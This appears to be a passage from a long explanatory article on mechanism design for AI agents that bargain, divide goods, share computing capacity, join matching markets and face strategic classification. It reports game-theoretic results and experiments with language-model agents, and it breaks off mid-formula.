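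Allowing a little slack in the split helps a lot. If the seller promises 55% and the buyer demands 50%, the agents still trade until the seller's estimate is about 11% above the buyer's. The model probably overstates the problem for agents that can haggle, since it allows only one offer and the principals can't override their limits. But a marketplace that hard-codes "half the surplus each" into both agents would have this problem.

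### Proving the signal and proving the rule

Xie considers two kinds of attestation that a seller's agent could attach to its offer. An attestation is proof, usually cryptographic or built into the hardware, of what a program received or did. Signal attestation proves what information the agent had about the item's value, and execution attestation proves that its price came from the rule the seller had committed to.

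In a version of Xie's example, an item is worth either 100 or 300 dollars to the buyer, with equal odds. Each agent gets a high or low signal about the value. The seller's signal is right 78% of the time and the buyer's 72%. Both agents use an equal-split rule. The seller's agent has received a high signal, so it estimates that the item is worth 256 dollars and asks for half of that, 128 dollars.

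| Signal of the buyer's agent | Most it will pay on its own estimate | Most it will pay once it knows the seller's signal | Result at a price of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 122 | 140 | Proof of the signal restores the trade |
| Low | 78 | 108 | No trade either way |

In the top row, both agents receive high signals about the item, but without evidence the deal still fails because neither knows the other's signal was also high. Signal attestation solves this. In the bottom row, the agents have conflicting information, and sharing it narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

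Execution attestation helps when the buyer's agent suspects that the seller's agent ignored its rule. Suppose the buyer's agent knows that both signals were high and would pay up to 140 dollars, but fears that the seller's agent charged as much as it thought the buyer would pay. If the buyer's agent lowers its limit by 15 dollars, to 125, as a precaution, it refuses the offer of 128. Proof that the rule produced the price makes the precaution unnecessary. Further proof about the signal would not help, because the buyer's agent already knows that both signals were high.

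One proof is sometimes enough. A buyer's agent that knows the seller's rule, and has proof that the seller's agent followed it, can work backwards from a price of 128 to an estimate of 256 and conclude that the signal was high. The buyer's agent needs both proofs when several combinations of signal and rule could have led to the same price. Neither proof helps if the seller promises 40% and the buyer insists on 60%, because the principals then disagree about the split.

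Proof can also change what principals tell their agents to do. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer who can't check the seller's conduct demands at least 25% of the estimated value, and the seller prices as aggressively as it can. Once the seller can prove restraint, it holds its price down and the buyer lowers its minimum to 5%. Both are better off, not counting the cost of the proof. The example shows only that such a shift is possible, since the buyer's choice depends on payoff differences of less than 0.01 and Xie has no experimental data.

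Sellers also lack the right incentive to supply proof. They may offer too little because the buyer gets the benefit of not having to check, or too much when proof of a high signal mainly helps them justify a high price. Neither kind of attestation proves what the item is worth. An auditor could confirm that the price was exactly half of $256 without knowing whether the buyer received half of the surplus.

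### Agents that don't play best responses

These predictions assume that agents find their best responses, but language models sometimes miss even easy ones. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a strategyproof auction, in which bidding one's true value is always a best response. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials, while another did so in only one of 30. The second model's bids were still close to its true value, and the item went to the right bidder every time.

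The gap is larger when agents bargain over several terms. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery time and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the terms. In some runs, the researchers also gave an agent a ranked list of the other side's priorities. An agent that plays best responses would use the list to give way on terms that matter little to it and demand something valuable in return. The table shows the average results on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

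| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller's agent the list helped the buyer. The seller did slightly worse, which could be due to chance with 100 negotiations per condition, but there is no sign of the gain a best-responding seller should have made.

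The agents understood the other side's priorities but had trouble using that knowledge. When informed buyers' agents named a seller's priority in their written reasoning, they were right more than about 70% of the time by the middle of a negotiation. Their instructions listed these priorities, which makes the result less impressive, but agents without a list also guessed better than chance. Sellers' agents tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. When they gave up their preferred car model or interior, the final price was within about 1,000 dollars of the price when the buyer gave way instead. The opening price predicted the final price far better than either side's weights did.

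Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to state before every offer what they would give and what they wanted in return. The deals were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

Models can also ignore changes that should alter the outcome. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models negotiate over a house and varied the seller's outside option and time pressure. Theory predicts a higher price when the seller has good alternatives and plenty of time. When the prompt included details of the house and its neighbourhood, three models reached the same median price whether the seller's bargaining position was strong or weak, and the fourth reached a higher median price when it was weak. These models were small even for 2025, so the result may not apply to the best current ones.

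Some models bargain much more like the theory's agents. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports 15,000 negotiations among five models, each of which knew only its own limit. When selling, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly enough to close the deal. It took 77% of the surplus as a seller and 47% as a buyer, the highest share in both roles. When Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, it got only 12% of the surplus.

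Depending on the model and its role, 86% to 98% of the negotiations that could benefit both sides ended in a deal. The values and format differ from those in the split-the-difference auction, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but these agents lost far fewer trades than the 44% lost in that auction's equilibrium. Some agents also made deals they should have refused. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own cost 11.5% of the time. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes nobody takes part at an expected loss, so it doesn't strictly apply to agents that can be persuaded to accept one.

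An equilibrium is therefore a poor prediction of what a particular pair of models will do in the short term. In the car experiment, it would probably have got even the direction of the effect wrong, since a designer reasoning from best responses would have expected the list to help the seller. A designer can predict short-term behaviour better by running the actual models in both roles, and can then calculate how much each model would gain by switching to a best response to the other's observed behaviour. If that gain is large, the observed outcome is unlikely to last, because a principal can capture the gain by training the agent or buying a better one.

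## Sharing goods and capacity among agents that can misreport

The buyer and seller of the bicycle could use money to make up for an uneven deal. Agents will also have to share things without using money, such as inherited furniture, time on a computing cluster or places at a nursery school. The operator can then hand out only the goods, and must rely on the agents' own reports of what those goods are worth.

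Fairness and strategyproofness conflict sharply when agents divide indivisible goods without payments. *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that strategyproof rules for this problem are often little more than dictatorships. Even with two agents, no such rule can guarantee a fixed fraction of any commonly used fairness standard. A rule can protect an agent from envy only by giving it more of what it claims to want, which gives the agent a reason to adjust its claims. Drawing lots for every good avoids the problem, since no agent can gain by lying and all have the same chances. But one agent may win everything, and many goods will go to agents that have little use for them.

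Researchers have therefore asked instead whether the result is still fair by the agents' true values when every agent misreports in whatever way benefits it most. *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents* (2023) calls this property equilibrium fairness. If a rule has it, the operator doesn't need to find out the true values.

### Taking turns to pick

Round-robin is the simplest rule that passes. Each agent submits a ranking of the goods, and the operator goes round the agents in a fixed order, giving each one its highest-ranked good still available. Suppose two agents share four goods, and each agent's value for a set of goods is the sum of its values for the individual goods.

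| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent 2's value | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

If both agents rank the goods honestly and agent 1 goes first, agent 1 gets *a* and *c*, which it values at 15, and agent 2 gets *b* and *d*, which it values at 11. Neither agent envies the other.

But agent 1 can do better, because agent 2 has little interest in *a* and will leave it for later. If agent 1 ranks *b* first, it gets *b*, agent 2 takes *c*, agent 1 takes *a*, and agent 2 is left with *d*. Agent 1 now has *a* and *b*, worth 16 to it. The value of agent 2's share falls from 11 to 9, and it envies agent 1, whose share it values at 12. The division is still EF1 (envy vanishes when one item is removed from the other's share), since agent 2 would value agent 1's share at only 2 without *b*.

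This is an equilibrium because agent 1 has its two favourite goods and agent 2 can't get more than 9 once *b* has gone. But agent 2 could have defended itself by pretending to want *a*. Suppose both agents submit the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. If agent 1 goes for *b* first, agent 2 takes *a*, and agent 1 ends up with 11 instead of 15. So agent 1 takes *a* first, and this second equilibrium gives the honest division again even though agent 2's ranking is false.

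*Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* (2021) proved that when two agents use round-robin and neither randomises its report, every equilibrium is EF1 by their true values. The paper also claimed this for any number of agents, but most of its authors have since corrected that claim. In *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin*, Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample with three agents and eight goods.

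The corrected proof for two agents is short. Let *h* be agent *i*'s value for the best good that it doesn't receive. The agent could always change its ranking to put first the goods in its share that it values above *h*, which it would still get, and then pick honestly. Comparing its equilibrium share with the result of that plan shows that, with *n* agents,

*v*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ) + *h*(*n* − 1)/*n* ≥ *v*ᵢ(all goods)/*n*.

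The two agents' shares contain all the goods, so doubling both sides gives *v*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*S*ⱼ) − *h*. This is EF1 because *h* is the value of the best good in the other share.

With three agents, the inequality no longer determines how the other goods are divided between the two rivals, so one of them may hold too many of the valuable ones. In the counterexample, agent 2 values *a*, *b* and *c* at 8 each, *x*, *y* and *z* at 5 each, and *p* and *q* at 2 each. The other two agents value all goods equally, so they don't care which ones they get. In one equilibrium, agent 1 gets *a*, *b* and *c*, while agent 2 gets *x*, *y* and *z*, which it values at 15. Agent 2 still values agent 1's share at 16 after any one good is removed, so EF1 narrowly fails.

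Agent 2 can't gain by going after *b*. It would get *b* and *x*, but agent 3 would take *y* and agent 1 would take *z*, leaving agent 2 with *q*. That share is also worth 15. It is the same share agent 2 would get by ranking the goods honestly, and it does satisfy EF1, because agent 1 is left with *a*, *c* and *z*. So agent 2's false ranking gains it nothing and leaves it with more to envy.

The general guarantee is weaker than EF1. In every equilibrium, each agent values its own share at least half as much as any other agent's share with one good removed. Adding one more good would also always bring the agent up to a proportional share. Both guarantees hold even if the order of picking changes between rounds. Amanatidis and colleagues also construct equilibria in which the fraction falls almost to two thirds, so the best possible guarantee lies between a half and two thirds.

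These guarantees suit language-model agents better than most equilibrium results do, because each one requires only that the agent's own report be a best response to the other agents' reports, whatever those are. The guarantees also weaken gradually when a report falls short of the best response. An agent that gets 90% of the value its best report would have earned still receives a share worth at least 45% of any other agent's share with one good removed.

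An honest agent is even safer, because it always finds the division EF1. It values the good it takes on each turn at least as much as any good a rival takes in the next round, since it could have taken the rival's good instead. This covers everything the rival takes except its first pick, and EF1 allows one good to be ignored. A principal with a weak agent can therefore secure this guarantee by telling the agent to rank honestly.

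### Envy-cycle elimination

Round-robin can fail when goods are worth more together than apart, like a printer and its ink. Envy-cycle elimination handles such cases when agents are honest. It hands out one good at a time, always to an agent that nobody envies. If every agent is envied by someone, some of them must form a cycle, such as agent 1 envying agent 2, 2 envying 3, and 3 envying 1. Each agent in the cycle then takes the share it envies, and the process continues. The result is EF1 by the reported values, as long as an extra good never makes a share worse.

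Agents can manipulate this rule much more easily, because reported envy also decides who receives the next good. Suppose two agents each value the first good at 0 and the second at 1. Agent 1 is first in line, so it gets the first good. If agent 2 is honest, it reports no envy, so agent 1 stays first in line and gets the second good too. If agent 2 claims to value the first good, it appears to envy agent 1 and gets the second good instead, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1. In general, there is no limit to the factor by which an agent can increase its payoff by lying.

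The rule may have no equilibrium either. In one version, each recipient gets the good that it reported as most valuable. With two agents and three equally valuable goods, whichever agent has only one good can always change its report to get two, so no pair of reports is an equilibrium. Amanatidis and colleagues therefore study what the envy-cycle rule guarantees to a single agent that plays a best response to the others. The table gives their results for agents that value a set of goods at the sum of the individual goods' values. "Half of EF1" means that the agent values its share at least half as much as any other share with one good removed.

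| Number of agents | Goods come up in a fixed order | Recipient gets the good it reported as most valuable | Recipient gets the next good on a separate wish list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | EF1 | Half of EF1 | EF1 |
| 3 | No guarantee | A third of EF1 | A third of EF1 |
| 4 or more | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The wish list helps because an agent can exaggerate its value for one good, to protect its claim to that good, without changing the order in which it picks the others.

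With four or more agents, every version in the table has equilibria in which an agent's share is worth an arbitrarily small fraction of what EF1 requires. A few very valuable goods cause this. If at most one good is worth more to the agent than its whole share, that share is worth at least 1/(2*n* − 3) of what EF1 requires with *n* agents, or one fifth with four.

The guarantee is stronger for the maximin share, which is what an agent could guarantee itself by sorting the goods into *n* piles and taking the worst. In the two versions where the recipient chooses, a best-responding agent gets at least *n*/(2*n* − 1) of its maximin share, which is more than half for any number of agents. An operator with many strategic agents can therefore promise each of them a decent minimum under this rule, but not much about how what it gets will compare with what the others get. The result is always EF1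 for an agent that reports honestly, as with round-robin.

### Sharing computing capacity over time

Computing capacity is easy to divide, but agents' needs change from hour to hour. The usual rule is max-min fairness, which raises the smallest allocation as far as possible, then the next smallest, and never gives any agent more than it requests. If three agents request 1/4, 3/8 and all of a machine, they get 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8.

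The rule is strategyproof when applied separately in each round, but its allocations don't depend on who received less in earlier rounds. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example with three agents that each contribute one unit of capacity per round to a shared pool. Two of them want two units in each of three rounds. The third wants nothing until the last round, when it wants six. The first two get 4 units each in total, while the third gets only 1, although it lent out its capacity in the first two rounds.

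Dynamic max-min fairness corrects this by evening out the running totals instead of each round's allocations. In the example, the third agent gets all three units in the last round, so each agent finishes with three. But this gives agents a reason to lie, because an agent with a low total gets priority later.

*Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) illustrates this with three users and eight units per round. User 1 wants all eight units in every round, user 2 wants them in rounds 1 and 3, and user 3 wants them only in round 2.

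| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | User 1's total | User 2's total | User 3's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 is honest | 4 / 4 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 6 | 3 / 5 / 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| User 1 requests nothing in round 1 | 0 / 8 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 4 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

User 1 requests nothing in round 1, so it enters round 2 with the same total as user 3 and gets half of the capacity, which it wouldn't have got otherwise. In round 3, it recovers much of what it gave up to user 2. The capacity that users 1 and 2 gain overall comes from user 3.

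With a single resource, Fikioris and colleagues prove that an agent never gains by overstating its demand under dynamic max-min fairness, because the extra capacity is useless to it and counts against it in later rounds. Understating can help, but it never raises an agent's total by more than half, and the largest gain they construct is about 41%. Understating is also risky. If user 1's work had ended after round 2, understating would have left it with 4 units instead of 6. An agent has to predict everyone's demand to know whether taking less now will get it more later, so agents that forecast well would face less risk.

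Agents often need several resources at once, such as processors and memory. The rule then equalizes how much each agent uses of the resource it needs most. Agents still gain nothing by overstating their needs if every agent uses every resource, but they can gain when some agents use only a few. Agents can also gain more by understating their needs when they need the resources in very different proportions.

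Dynamic max-min fairness has another weakness that doesn't involve lying. It counts everything agents have received, whether or not they took it from another agent. Suppose two agents contribute one unit each per round. In round 1, agent A uses one unit and agent B needs nothing, so A takes nothing from B. In round 2, both want two units, and the rule evens out their totals by giving A 0.5 and B 1.5. A finishes with 1.5 units over the two rounds, but would have had 2 if it had kept its own unit each round.

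Zahedi and Freeman propose credit fairness to prevent this. Under a credit-fair rule, an agent earns credits when others use capacity it lent and owes credits when it borrows. Its fair claim in each round is its contribution plus any credits or minus any debts. No agent may receive more than its claim while another receives less than both its claim and its demand. In the example above, nobody used B's idle unit, so B earned no credit and each agent gets one unit in round 2. If the rule also wastes no capacity, an honest agent never ends up with less than it would have had alone.

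LendRecoup first meets each agent's demand up to its credit-adjusted claim. It gives any remaining capacity to agents that still want more, starting with those that have received least relative to their contributions. Agents then gain one credit for each unit they lend and lose one for each unit they borrow. Misreporting can't increase the amount of useful capacity an agent gets in the current round, and overstating demand can use up credits on units the agent doesn't need. The proof doesn't rule out a gain from misreporting over several rounds.

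Under LendRecoup, an agent can gain over several rounds by understating its needs. In one five-round example, an agent that truly needs one unit in the first round requests none, builds up credit and finishes with 4.5 units instead of 4. Switching to another mechanism can't fully solve this. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can be credit-fair, strategyproof and free of waste while treating agents the same regardless of who they are.

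The comparison of the mechanisms used May 2011 records of processor requests from a Google cluster of about 12,500 machines. Each of the 50 simulations had 50 agents and 500 rounds of 15 minutes, and each agent contributed capacity equal to its average demand.

| | Dynamic max-min | LendRecoup | Max-min in each round separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents worse off than with their own capacity alone | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |
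| Worst-off agent's total, relative to having its own capacity alone | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lowest total as a fraction of the highest, adjusted for contributions | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

About a third of agents lost out under dynamic max-min fairness, but even the worst-off agent typically lost only 4%. Dynamic max-min fairness also kept the totals more equal than LendRecoup did. The choice between them depends largely on whether agents can leave. A company sharing its own cluster among its departments may care more about equal totals, while independent firms that pool their machines will want a guarantee that joining can't leave them worse off. The simulation used the recorded demands unchanged, so it doesn't show how either mechanism would perform if agents misreported.

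### Bidding with money or points

An operator can also make agents bid for what they claim to want. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an auction for holiday accommodation, and they consider giving agents their own currency, partly separated from ordinary money. Bidding discourages exaggeration because an agent that bids heavily for one thing has less to spend on the next. In an auction with ordinary money, however, richer principals can outbid those with greater need.

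*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes a way to discourage users from exaggerating their need for a resource that only one of them can have at a time. In each round, two users drawn at random from a large population compete for the resource. A user gains karma points by giving way and loses them by taking the resource. If users can choose how many points to bid, one with a flexible deadline can give way now and save its points for something urgent. A user that claimed everything was urgent would soon run out of points.

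Points remove the advantage of wealth only as long as nobody can buy them, and even then users with better agents keep an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and they warn that very frequent dealings could widen these differences. In a points system, a more capable agent would be better at predicting when competition will be low and saving its bids for those times.

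### Matching applicants to places

Strategyproof rules work much better when each agent can receive only one thing, such as a school place, a job or a delivery slot. EF1 doesn't help designers choose among allocations in these cases, because every allocation satisfies it: removing the only item in another agent's share always ends the envy. Designers usually aim for stability instead. A match is stable if no one would rather be unmatched, and no applicant and provider would both rather have each other than what they got.

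Suppose agents A, B and C each want a delivery slot. A and B both prefer morning, and B's second choice is noon. C prefers noon, then morning. Every provider ranks A above B and B above C. Two well-known mechanisms assign these slots differently.

Under the Boston mechanism, which that city once used to assign school places, providers make final decisions on all first choices before they look at any second choices. If everyone is honest, A gets morning and C gets noon. B, whose first choice went to A, gets evening because noon is already taken. B can get noon by listing it first, because the noon provider prefers B to C.

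Under deferred acceptance, providers can drop an application they hold when a better one arrives. After losing morning to A, B applies for noon and displaces C, getting the slot without having to lie. Deferred acceptance is stable and strategyproof for applicants, but no mechanism can be stable and strategyproof for both sides. Providers' agents could therefore still gain by misreporting.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether language models respond to these rules as theory predicts. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played five applicants and five providers in markets for jobs, high-school places and nursery places, with 100 trials of each combination of settings. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, so profitable lies were as easy as possible to find. The prompts explained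 each mechanism without naming it or saying whether honesty was the best strategy.

| Mechanism | Strategyproof for applicants? | Honest rankings from language models | Honest rankings from people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

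Random serial dictatorship puts applicants in a random order and lets each take its favourite remaining place. The human figures for it come from experiments with different instructions, so this comparison is rough. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance identifies applicants that displaced someone from a place and later lost it themselves, then reruns the process without those applications. This can give applicants better places, but it also creates some opportunities to gain by lying. In the first two rows, which use the same two sets of preferences as the human experiment, people were more honest under the adjusted version, while the models were more honest under the strategyproof one.

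The Boston mechanism produced far more false rankings than any of the others. To see whether misreporting helped, Hoshino and colleagues compared each agent's match with the one it would have had if everyone had been honest. Agents that misreported under the Boston mechanism mostly got a place they liked better, or the same place. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, few of the false rankings got the agent a better place, and many got it a worse one.

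This analysis wasn't part of the registered plan, and its baseline changes everyone's reports at once, so some agents may have done better because of others' lies rather than their own. A stricter test would change one agent's ranking at a time and keep the others fixed.

The models sometimes lied even when lying could not help them. Under top trading cycles, a strategyproof mechanism in which applicants in effect trade their priorities at different providers, Gemini was typically honest only 70–90% of the time. These lies could still make the overall match worse. In some job-market settings, fewer than half of the matches under this mechanism were efficient for the applicants.

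The models sometimes named a mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning without prompting. Some of their honesty may come from training on text about these mechanisms, and they might not respond the same way to a newly invented rule. GPT-5.2 also ran with its extra reasoning turned off. A stronger model might find more of the profitable lies under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, but it could not gain by lying under ordinary deferred acceptance.

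A mechanism usually worked much better than letting the agents negotiate. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match at least 86% of the time in every setting. Agents that talked in randomly assigned pairs found one at most 60% of the time in any setting. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better than those in random pairs and almost always found a stable match in a few settings, but their results varied much more.

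### Which mechanism suits which case

| Case | Mechanism | What agents can still gain by misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents share separate goods | Round-robin | A better share, but every equilibrium is EF1 |
| Three or more agents share separate goods | Round-robin, with honest ranking as the default for weak agents | A better share; a best-responding agent keeps at least half of EF1 |
| Some goods are worth more together | Envy-cycle elimination, if most agents are likely to be honest | Potentially a great deal, though honest agents still find the result EF1 |
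| Departments share an owner's computing capacity | Dynamic max-min fairness | Nothing by overstating with one resource; up to half as much again by understating |
| Independent firms pool their capacity | LendRecoup | Nothing in the current round; sometimes more in later rounds by understating |
| Capacity is shared and honest reports matter most | Max-min fairness in each round separately | Nothing, but frequent lenders may never get their capacity back |
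| Users repeatedly compete for one resource, with varying urgency | Bidding with points that nobody can buy | An advantage from predicting when others will bid low |
| Each applicant needs one place, and providers have priorities | Deferred acceptance | Nothing for applicants; providers may gain |
| Each applicant needs one place, and nobody has priority | Random serial dictatorship | Nothing |

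## Applying group parity rules to applicants that adapt

A bicycle shop decides whom to give credit based on facts about each applicant, many of which the applicant's agent supplies. Strategic classification is the study of decisions like this. A decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and the applicants spend money or effort changing what they submit in order to pass. Moritz Hardt and three co-authors introduced the standard version in 2016.

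### What an applicant gains by gaming

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, write an applicant's payoff as

*u*(*x*, *x*′) = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)/*B*.

Here *x* is the truth about the applicant, *x*′ is what it submits, and *f* is 1 if the rule accepts an application and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of the change is *c*, and *B*, the manipulation budget, is the highest cost that acceptance is worth to the applicant. An applicant therefore alters its application only if the honest version would fail, the altered one would pass, and the cost is no more than *B*. Suppose each extra point on a credit score costs 1 and the budget is 10. With a cutoff of 60, an applicant with a score of 55 will add five points, but one with a score of 45 won't add any, because reaching the cutoff would cost 15. The added points don't make the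 applicant any more likely to repay the loan.

Most of this work models human applicants, who might open extra credit cards or memorise answers to interview questions. The payoff formula applies equally well to an agent, but software makes some changes almost effortless. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite technology résumés without adding any facts, and scored them with an open-source screening program. They used 50 résumés from people in the right occupation and 50 from people in other occupations. For a product manager's job, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 raised the scores of résumés from other occupations to about the level of unedited résumés from the right one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, which were cheaper, did not significantly improve scores on average. Some résumés scored worse after rewriting, and a second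 rewrite changed little.

Whether human applicants try to game a hiring rule depends largely on how much effort or money it takes. When it takes almost none, nearly everyone will try, and the result depends more on how good each applicant's software is. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the employer rewrite every résumé with its own model and consider both versions, so that applicants with weak software get some of the benefit of good software. They prove that this makes hiring fairer and more accurate when the employer sets its threshold to let no unqualified applicant through. Their proof assumes that the two groups' original résumés are equally good, so the method addresses only unequal access to software.

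### How a stricter cutoff can widen the gap

Suppose the bicycle shop gives credit to anyone who scores at least 50. In group A, 40% of applicants score 70, 40% score 55 and 20% score 30. In group B, the figures are 20%, 20% and 60%. The shop accepts 80% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. To move closer to group parity, it raises the cutoff to 60. If no applicants game their scores, it accepts 40% of group A and 20% of group B, and the gap falls to 20 points.

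But agents respond to the new cutoff by raising scores. If group A's agents can add 10 points and group B's can add only 3, applicants from A who start at 55 reach 65 and get their credit back, while those from B reach 58 and don't.

| Points that gaming can add | Accepted at a cutoff of 50 (A / B) | Gap | Accepted at a cutoff of 60 (A / B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% / 40% | 40 | 40% / 20% | 20 |
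| 10 for A, 3 for B | 80% / 40% | 40 | 80% / 20% | 60 |
| 10 for both | 80% / 40% | 40 | 80% / 40% | 40 |
| 20 for both | 100% / 100% | 0 | 80% / 40% | 40 |

The second row shows a fairness reversal, since the stricter rule leaves a gap of 60 points and the old cutoff would have left 40. The only people the stricter rule still keeps out are members of group B who would have qualified before.

Unequal ability to game is realistic. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) cites earlier findings that people from minority groups often find it harder to change their features. But the last row shows that a reversal can happen even when everyone can add the same 20 points. A cutoff of 50 then accepts everybody, while a cutoff of 60 still separates the groups. Adding 20 points has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by 20, so a cutoff of 60 works like a cutoff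 of 40 for honest applicants.

### When reversals happen

Estornell and colleagues give every applicant the same budget and compare an ordinary rule, which maximises accuracy, with one that trades some accuracy for a smaller gap between groups in acceptance rates. The gap can be measured among all applicants, only the qualified ones, or only the unqualified ones. For a rule with a single score and a cutoff, they prove that if the fairer cutoff is higher than the ordinary one, some budget produces a reversal. If the error rate and the gap each have just one turning point as the cutoff rises, reversals occur only when the fairer cutoff is higher. The earlier version of the paper, *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021), explains that the fairer cutoff tends to be higher when the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the ordinary cutoff. Rejecting the people there then narrows the gap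 with the least loss of accuracy, but they also need the least gaming to get back in. In the shop's case, they are the applicants who score 55.

The proof guarantees a reversal for some budget, but that budget may be so large that the ordinary rule accepts nearly everyone, as in the last row of the table. A reversal there would be a poor reason to prefer the ordinary rule. The experiments are more worrying, because reversals often appeared over a considerable range of budgets. The table shows acceptance rates before any gaming, for rules based on two features.

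| What the rule predicts | Groups | Ordinary rule | Fairer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men / women | 63% / 45% | 42% / 39% |
| A community with little crime | White / non-white | 84% / 26% | 62% / 23% |
| Passing the bar exam | White / non-white | 64% / 35% | 62% / 51% |

The first two fairer rules narrow the gap mainly by rejecting people from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate falls slightly too. Estornell and colleagues link this kind of rule to reversals. The third instead accepts many more non-white applicants, who then have no reason to game it, and it stayed fairer than the ordinary rule over a broad range of budgets.

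In data on reoffending, reversals were common when the rule used a single feature but infrequent when it used several. They were even larger when the rule took group membership into account and applicants could lie about their group.

A stricter rule can also become more accurate than the looser one when people game, because its higher cutoff offsets inflated scores. A lender might therefore have a good business reason to keep it even after a reversal. But a lender that wants a smaller gap should calculate acceptance rates after gaming for several cutoffs, and look first for ways to accept more qualified people from the disadvantaged group. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) instead proposes minimizing error for the group with the highest error, and accounts for differences between groups in how hard it is to game the rule.

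### Publishing the rule or hiding it

Applicants will still try to pass if the shop keeps its rule secret to prevent gaming, but they may guess wrong about what the rule requires.

Suppose the shop uses a cutoff of 60 for group A and 50 for group B, but applicants believe that everyone faces a cutoff of 55. A member of group A scoring 52 works up to 55 and is rejected, though it could have reached 60 if it had known. A member of group B scoring 45 also works up to 55, twice the increase it needed. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to argue that when a fairness rule is hidden, fewer qualified applicants are accepted and both groups put more effort into changing their applications. The model counts some of that effort as real improvement, so a rejected applicant may be one that would have repaid.

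Secrecy can also make the decision-maker less accurate. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students might study earlier years' admission cutoffs. Applicants who know the rule and can't pass it don't change their applications, so the decision-maker gets accurate data about them. If they don't know the rule, they may change their applications anyway, and the decision-maker learns from misleading data.

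In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows by a factor of up to 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* measures how much weight older rules keep in applicants' memories, or by a factor equal to the number of profiles that applicants can make look identical. With *γ* = 0.9, the first factor is 10. These worst-case results cover only accuracy and assume a decision-maker that doesn't randomise, so we can't infer from them how hiding a rule would affect the gap between groups.

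A firm can also disclose its rule partially. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) proposes publishing a set of possible rules that includes the real one. In a simplified version of the paper's example, two thirds of applicants are qualified, and the rest can disguise their applications to look qualified. Disguise lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.75, and acceptance raises it by 1. If the firm publishes its rule, unqualified applicants gain 0.25 by gaming it, so they all do, and a third of the firm's decisions are wrong. If the firm instead announces only that it uses one of two rules, which applicants consider equally likely, and only one of the two would accept a disguised application, gaming has a 50% chance of success and an expected loss of 0.25. The unqualified applicants then stay honest, and the firm's actual rule classifies everyone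 correctly.

### Publishing a list of possible fairness rules

Lv and colleagues apply the same idea to fairness rules and call it Partial Fairness Awareness. It works as follows.

1. The decision-maker publishes a list of fairness rules it might be using, and keeps the actual choice secret. The list might contain no fairness rule at all, group parity, equalised odds (equal acceptance rates among qualified applicants and among unqualified ones) and predictive parity (accepted applicants are equally likely to be qualified in every group).
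2. An agent with no other information gives each rule on the list the same probability, which is 25% with four rules.
3. The agent works out its chance of acceptance under each rule, averages these chances using its current beliefs, and subtracts the cost of changing its application. It submits the application that scores best.
4. After the decision, it shifts its beliefs towards the rules that made that decision more likely.
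5. It applies again with its new beliefs.

In step 4, the agent's belief *b* in each rule *m* becomes proportional to

*b*(*m*) × *P*(decision under *m*)^*η*,

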